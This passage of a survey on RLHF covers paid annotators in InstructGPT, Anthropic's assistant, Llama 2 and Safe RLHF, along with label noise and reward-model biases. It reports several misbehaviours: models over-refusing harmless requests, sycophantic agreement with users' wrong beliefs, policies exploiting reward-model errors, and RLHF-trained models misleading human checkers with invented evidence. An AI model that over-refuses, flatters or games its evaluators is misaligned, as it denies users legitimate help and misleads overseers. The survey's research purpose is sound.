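Constraints relax a different assumption, that the model should pursue approval without limit. Examples include the agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues and the bans on influence in the table. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues more broadly for training on what people reject instead of what they prefer. On this view, what makes an answer "better" depends on endless details of context, and models learn agreeableness as a proxy for it, whereas errors such as a false fact or a broken format are separate and can be checked. Cheng expects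 each new prohibition to narrow the permitted answers until nearly all that remain are acceptable.

The paper reports no new experiments, and some of its best evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check which answers are wrong. Users giving live feedback have to spot errors themselves, and a user who shares a misconception will not mark a response wrong for agreeing with it. Prohibitions can also rule out too much, as Carroll and colleagues found when only inaction satisfied their prohibitions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone are hard to define through prohibitions, and would keep preference comparisons for those.

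## Training experiments with paid annotators

In the theory, raters' preferences are given, but a company that pays annotators chooses them and tells them what to prefer. Later work followed the pattern of four projects from 2022 and 2023: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's first helpful and harmless assistant, Meta's Llama 2, and Safe RLHF from Peking University. Their models were weak by today's standards, but the projects still matter because their developers described the annotators and data in detail, and because they exposed a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which companies want from a chatbot. Helpfulness means doing what the user asks and doing it well, while harmlessness means not causing or assisting harm to the user or others.

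### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to follow instructions. They recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. A screening test checked whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they wrote replies to delicate requests. Among the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, and about three-quarters were under 35.

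The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and they had written most of those prompts themselves. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and optimised GPT-3 against it with PPO.

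On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also included a few examples of good behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model didn't necessarily know as much as GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task at all. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while the large InstructGPT model began the story. The RLHF run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

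The effect on harm was mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, about the same amount when it didn't, and much more when the prompt asked for something toxic. The instructions help to explain this, because they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse harmful requests for later work, and warned that such a model might also refuse innocuous ones.

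The instructions may also have had smaller side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Researchers call this loss of ability an alignment tax. A large loss would give developers a reason to prefer models trained without RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF. They added the average log-probability of that text, weighted by a coefficient γ, to the usual objective. This removed most of the loss with little effect on the contractors' preferences.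 A stronger KL penalty worked less well, since it sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Even with the extra term, the model scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

The models in the main comparison had the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference in the contractors' preferences must come from the later training. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had supplied the labels. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those inside it.

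The second group of contractors agreed with the first, which shows that the training didn't just fit the quirks of 40 people. But both groups came from the same suppliers and did the same paid job, so their agreement doesn't show that customers would make the same choices, let alone the people who use customers' products. Ouyang and colleagues point out that customers and users can want different things, since a customer may want users to spend as long as possible on its platform. Contractors also couldn't see where an answer would be used, and the researchers stopped asking them whether answers were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation.

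### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, addressed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI had postponed. They recruited crowdworkers on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the chosen one.

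Workers did two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or trying to draw out abusive language, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing, not their labels, and at one point about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

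The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a five-week period in which the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week. They had found that reward models become unreliable at high scores. To test this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. At first the policy's scores rose on both models. After about 150,000 training samples the two models' scores diverged, because the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. Labelling the newest policy's answers gives the next reward model more high-scoring examples to learn from.

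Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of helpfulness data. One learned from comparisons of the original model's replies, and the other from an even mixture of early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The later data therefore helped, though part of the benefit may have come from the workers, who the researchers think probably got better during the project.

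In these experiments, the alignment tax, the loss of ability caused by alignment training, also varied with model size. On average, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when they answered without worked examples. The small models may have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the feedback was on replies from much larger ones.

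### Why the models became evasive

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply in the red-teaming data, and one trained only on the red-teaming data did equally badly at picking the more helpful reply. A model that had learned nothing about the other task would score around 50%, so scores well below that mean the helpfulness labels often favor the kind of reply that the red-teaming labels mark as more harmful. If someone asks for help with a robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one.

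Many early policies trained on both sets gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

One reason is that refusing is easy to learn. A model only has to recognise a harmful-looking request and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which probably earns a very good harmlessness score. Being helpful takes a different skill for every request. Consistent with this, the policy's harmlessness scores rose during training to the very top of the range found in the red-teaming data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range.

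The labelling task made matters worse because workers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it, so red-teaming conversations deteriorated turn by turn. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but after the first turn there were no examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers had in mind replies like those of a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply instead, although in early versions of that task some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and then reward the model for resisting.

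The evasiveness came partly from how Anthropic collected its labels, and the researchers reduced it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. The final assistant was still very helpful and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone, but crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only model.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also depended on model size. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of ten percentage points. Models of every size failed on a task when their training data left it out. When the data covered both tasks, larger models were more accurate on both and less sensitive to the exact mix. In another test, weighting errors on harmlessness ten times as heavily lowered accuracy on helpfulness by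 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest.

They suggest that a larger model is better at telling a reasonable request from a harmful one, which would let it apply a different standard to each. The criterion behind a label is hidden context in the sense of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but here it can often be inferred from the request. This finding concerns reward models, and a policy trained with a fairly accurate one can still become evasive if refusing is the easiest way to score well.

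### Two reward models in Llama 2

Meta responded by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an open model trained on more than 1.4 million new comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had collected. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe replies and labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

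In 18% of the safety pairs, the preferred reply was safe and the other was not. Both replies were safe in 47% of pairs, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed that people would also consider safer replies better. The developers thereby settled part of the conflict themselves before training began. The answers that annotators wrote for supervised fine-tuning could also be cautious. In a published example, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator writes a refusal saying that intentionally hurting someone's feelings is "never acceptable". A model trained to imitate many such answers will learn to refuse harmless jokes.

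Using separate reward models for safety and helpfulness mainly improved accuracy on helpfulness comparisons. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, 64.5% of the time against 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was wider where annotators had called one reply "significantly better", with the helpfulness model identifying the more helpful reply 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. Unlike Anthropic's models, neither fell below chance on the other's task, probably because Touvron and colleagues trained each on some of both kinds of data.

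During PPO, Meta combined the scores with a switch:

- reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

In a weighted sum, a harmful answer can still score well if it is helpful enough. The switch prevents this whenever it detects the harm. On Meta's test data, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies, which is why the tags on prompts matter. But on a tagged prompt the helpfulness score has no influence, so a useful and safe answer beats a bare refusal only if the safety model scores it higher. Touvron and colleagues drew a tenth of the safety model's training data from helpfulness comparisons, and found this especially useful for choosing between two safe replies.

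In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model was about as helpful as the ChatGPT of the time, winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. The evaluation tested the whole recipe, including the amount of data and five rounds of RLHF, so we can't tell from it how much the separate reward models contributed. The rounds also caused a small alignment tax. The third version, which learned only from the second version's best answers, was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

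### A constraint on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. A data company tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept 70, who had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. They labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from violence to controversial political topics. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The annotators never had to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and they agreed with each other somewhat more than annotators who gave a single overall preference.

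The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers a higher score. For each pair its loss is

−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ · C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ · C(better))

where "worse" is the more harmful answer, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the familiar Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two terms fix it by pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. A score of zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt.

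Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The margin d was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, which required an average cost of −3 or lower. To solve the problem they used a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a constraint into an adjustable penalty. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy maximises R − λC, while the multiplier λ follows its own rule with a step size α:

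log λ (new) = log λ (old) + α · λ · (average C + d)

When the policy is too harmful on average, the bracket is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. For example, a harmful but detailed answer might have R = 5 and C = 2, and a safe but less detailed one R = 1 and C = −3. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 4 and the safe one 2.5. At λ = 1, they score 3 and 4. The safe answer scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8.

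Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, adding new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. On the test prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings from head-to-head comparisons implied that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Neither result measures how often the model refused harmless requests.

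The researchers also trained policies on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting policies worse than Safe RLHF's. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right λ leads to the same optimum, so the advantage of Safe RLHF is that it finds a suitable weight during training and the developer does not have to guess. The researchers also collected single overall preferences on the first-round answers and ran conventional RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This is evidence against pooling the two judgments, although the comparison changed both the labels and the training method.

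A limit on the average cost allows rare but serious harm. If 95 answers have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of +10, the average is −3.3 and the policy passes. In the later rounds, the cost model also misjudged whether an answer was safe about one time in seven. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit.

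Newer work focuses on such guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that provably converge without a fitted reward model and can handle conversations of varying length. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limits to every policy that runs during training. Methods of this kind collect feedback on deliberately altered versions of the policy, so people could encounter a harmful version even if the finished model is safe. All these guarantees assume that the human feedback identifies harm correctly.

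### Over-refusal in later models

Anthropic noticed evasiveness that researchers now study as over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a typical example, "How to kill a python process", which is a routine question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to safety training that pairs harmful requests with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat some of it as a reason to refuse.

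*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. One of them, Llama-3-8B, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". How often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). A moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 21 models, but the result does count against the idea that each developer just picks a point on one fixed scale between helpful and safe. Models also differ in how well they tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

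A comparison across companies can miss a trade-off within each model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests for one more directly by applying different kinds of safety training to the same starting models. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One existing method reduced refusals of ordinary requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. Another blocked most harmful requests but often led to many more refusals of ordinary ones. The paper's own method, which trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, eased this trade-off, but the resulting models still refused some harmless requests.

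Refusal rates may also miss part of the problem. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most tests of over-refusal evaluate each prompt on its own, so they don't show whether a model that refused would have answered the same question if it were worded slightly differently.

### What people still label

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Anthropic had a language model instead of crowdworkers judge harmlessness, according to written principles. Crowdworkers still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. This spares people from having to provoke and read abusive text. It also fits Bai and colleagues' earlier view that human feedback is most valuable where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". For example, it is easier to write a rule against helping with robberies than a rule for what makes a good wedding speech.

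Written principles move value judgments from crowdworkers to whoever writes the principles. The change is only partial, because OpenAI had already made some of those judgments in its instructions, and Meta in its rule about unsafe replies. An AI judge also does not prevent evasiveness by itself. If its principles favour a bare refusal over a careful answer, the policy has the same incentive to refuse as it had under Anthropic's red-teaming labels.

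Budget comparisons by Banerjee and colleagues showed that AI feedback now competes with crowd labels on helpfulness too. People remain important for checking the automatic judges. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate each answer in a test set and found that their reward models' scores broadly followed the ratings. Dai and colleagues ranked their models with both GPT-4 and human judges. The two rankings largely agreed, but the gain in helpfulness was much larger in the human ratings (about 364 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings) than in GPT-4's (about 245).

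## Measurements of annotators and their labels

A training experiment can show how a set of labels affects a model, but not whether the labels are good. To assess label quality, researchers have several people judge the same answers, show one person the same answer twice, or compare the crowd's judgments with a careful fact-check.

### How often annotators agree

When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time; chance agreement would be 25%. They agreed with their paid labellers on 46% of summaries and 38% of the texts judged for sentiment. Choosing between two answers is easier, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. These labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with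 one another.

Agreement also depended on how much the summaries differed. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from an early model and the other from a human writer, but only about 65% when both came from the same RLHF policy. This is a problem for training in several rounds, because later rounds need comparisons between answers from a single, already improved model.

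Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These contractors had passed a screening test, but a second group who had not taken the test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't explain the first group's level of agreement.

Raw percentages overstate how much annotators agree, because two people who choose between two answers at random still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about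 which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By that measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so its annotators appear to agree more than they did.

### Carelessness and difference of opinion

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to identify causes of disagreement, then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of pairs, and mistakes or garbled text to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In one example, somebody asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could prefer either answer without making an error.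 The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and their own agreement on the causes was only moderate (a kappa of nearly 0.6). Still, carelessness alone seems unlikely to have produced this pattern.

To test whether individual annotators have stable opinions, which comparing different people can't show, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 such pairs, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than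 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from opinion research for an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the matter. They classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as non-attitudes. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so that share doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. Scores out of 100 are also probably less consistent than choices between two answers.

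Annotators disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because some of them would answer differently if asked again. Averaging their labels evens out careless errors, but it also hides differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the aggregated HelpSteer2 scores. When annotators agreed on which of two answers was better, the model's scores for the two differed by 1.57 points on average. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the scores still differed by 1.34.

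### What noise does to a reward gap

Suppose one answer in every pair really is better and annotators err independently, each choosing correctly with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 73% implies a is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong.

Now let Δ be the reward gap that careful annotators' choices would produce, and let ε be the chance that a slip reverses a label. The better answer's observed win rate q and the gap that Bradley-Terry learns from it are

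q = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ)

learned gap = log[q / (1 − q)]

With ε = 1/6, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.64, a gap of 2 to 1.12 and a gap of 4 to 1.53. No gap can exceed log 5, or about 1.61, however bad the worse answer is. The better answer still scores higher, but the largest gaps shrink most, so a dangerous mistake can score only a little worse than a clumsy sentence. A developer can offset the overall shrinkage by weakening the KL penalty, but this doesn't restore the gaps' relative sizes.

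Errors that favour one kind of answer do more harm than random errors. Suppose careful annotators would choose a correct answer over a confident wrong one 88% of the time. If hurried annotators miss the mistake half the time, and then choose the confident answer 90% of the time, but otherwise choose as careful annotators do, the correct answer is chosen in only 49% of comparisons. Its learned reward is then slightly lower than that of the wrong answer. Collecting more labels of the same kind would estimate the 49% more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

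### Agreement, confidence and length

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what kinds of answers annotators prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

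Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Other things being equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but RLHF can in theory turn a bias of about that size into a strong tendency to agree. The annotators in this dataset were also the users, so some of them may simply have rewarded answers they believed.

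In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive defence of each and a correction with an explanation. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, compared each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, rating the defence higher 45% of the time for the hardest group. It also rated the defence above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, but those corrections were single lines such as "I don't think that's right", so the defences may have rated higher largely because they had more content. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each defence.

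Sycophancy also has sources other than biased comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found some of it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the models that had only been pretrained, but present in every later version. Those later versions included models after supervised fine-tuning, so example answers may teach a model to abandon its answers when users object, before anyone compares its responses.

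Annotators miss more factual errors when a text sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. In the ordinary tone, crowdworkers marked 4.3% of outputs as factually wrong and the researchers 20.3%. In a cautious tone, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and in an assertive tone 2.2% and 24.6%. By the researchers' count, assertive outputs were wrong about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked them wrong about a third as often. The researchers knew what they were testing, and each of their percentages rests on only about 60 outputs, but the difference is large.

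Errors that annotators noticed had little influence on the overall score. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in outputs and a separate group rate the quality of the same kind of outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals before it learned to penalize factual errors.

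Annotators also preferred longer answers, until the text became repetitive. This is consistent with the disagreements over length in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because annotators can favour longer answers on average and still disagree about how long is too long. Lambert also mentions a bias towards answers with an appealing opening, and says that developers can detect and correct length and formatting biases more easily than sycophancy.

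### Which biases survive in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. They also tried a correction that takes little compute. To correct for length, for example, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's activations before scoring the answer.

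| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several newer models marked correct answers down for being long | Reduced the bias |
| Hedging | All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to a wrong answer with an expression of doubt | Reduced the bias |
| Position | All five favoured some places in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28% | Reduced the bias in three models |
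| Agreement with the user | They endorsed a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions that they otherwise got right | Could not reduce it without other losses, such as less agreement with users who were right |
| Style of a particular language model | Scores correlated weakly with how typical the text was of that model, by about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in some cases | The bias resisted simple correction |

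Developers of the newer reward models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and some overcorrected. On school mathematics problems, the overcorrected models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The bias against hedging discourages honesty, because accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain. These tests don't show how much of each bias came from human labels, since a reward model also inherits biases from the language model it starts from and from how developers filter the data.

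### Answers that are hard to judge

RLHF may also make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answer, and another to write short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. They didn't have enough human labels for the programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

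The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
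|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Their wrong arguments became more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not making less effort.

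In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and concluded that the training setup was unrealistic. The software had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

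Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model that could process the whole story, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking, but they had changed several things at once. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

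The human measurements hold despite this criticism. People did accept more of the later models' wrong outputs, which shows that a few minutes of checking gives little protection against a persuasive answer. The criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such models. The two studies together suggest that this depends on what information the policy and the reward model have. If both have the evidence, answering correctly can be the easier way to get approval. The danger is greatest where the policy lacks the information to answer well and the reward model can't distinguish knowledge from bluffing.

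### Who labels, and under what conditions

Who the annotators are affects the labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups. Background seems to matter much less for reliability. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict which annotators would contradict themselves, demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost nothing. A company can therefore change whose preferences it collects by recruiting people from different backgrounds, but it can't find consistent annotators that way.

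Instructions also affect labels. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators' overall quality scores matched specific errors more closely when the same people had just checked for those errors. So a developer who wants factual mistakes to affect the overall scores can partly achieve this by asking about them first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a more thorough approach, in which labellers work from several written rules and give a separate preference for each.

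Hosking and colleagues paid annotators a median of more than £13 an hour, so low pay seems an unlikely cause of poor labels in their study. But they paid by the piece, at 60p for checking a pair of outputs for errors. At that hourly rate, the typical worker spent less than three minutes reading two outputs and looking for several kinds of mistake, although the instructions said to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The summarisation project paid its labellers by the hour, so they earned no more by rushing.

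Some workers save time by giving the task to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, they estimated around 30%, and found that asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Both studies used writing tasks, but somebody comparing two answers can consult a chatbot just as easily and leaves less of a trace, since the only output is a click. A company may then pay human rates for a model's choices and mistake them for independent evidence.

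The industry has moved away from casual crowdwork. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models, and that buyers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. Besides preferences, companies now buy prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. As models improve, fewer people can tell whether an answer is right. Jafari and colleagues add that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field, which gives each expert's opinions a lot of weight.

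### How well the remedies work

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces errors caused by carelessness. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, agreement would have risen to about 78%, so most of the noise on this task seems to average out. Excluding the workers with the poorest agreement did not help. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that when they had disagreed, one of them had often missed something, though some may just have given in. Three labels cost three times as much as one, and on questions of taste a majority vote only discards the minority's preferences.

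Annotator models estimate how reliable each person is and weight their labels accordingly. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for the 227 annotators of MultiPref. It raised the length-adjusted win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard benchmark from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also reports gains from modelling consistency, but has not yet tested larger models. However, the labels of someone with unusual tastes can look just like those of someone careless. Most disagreement in MultiPref seems to be about taste, so part of RE-PO's improvement may come from ignoring people whose tastes the benchmark doesn't represent either.

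Dropping annotators for inconsistency has a similar problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Careful people may notice more harm, but the filter may also partly select for severity, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not tested whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

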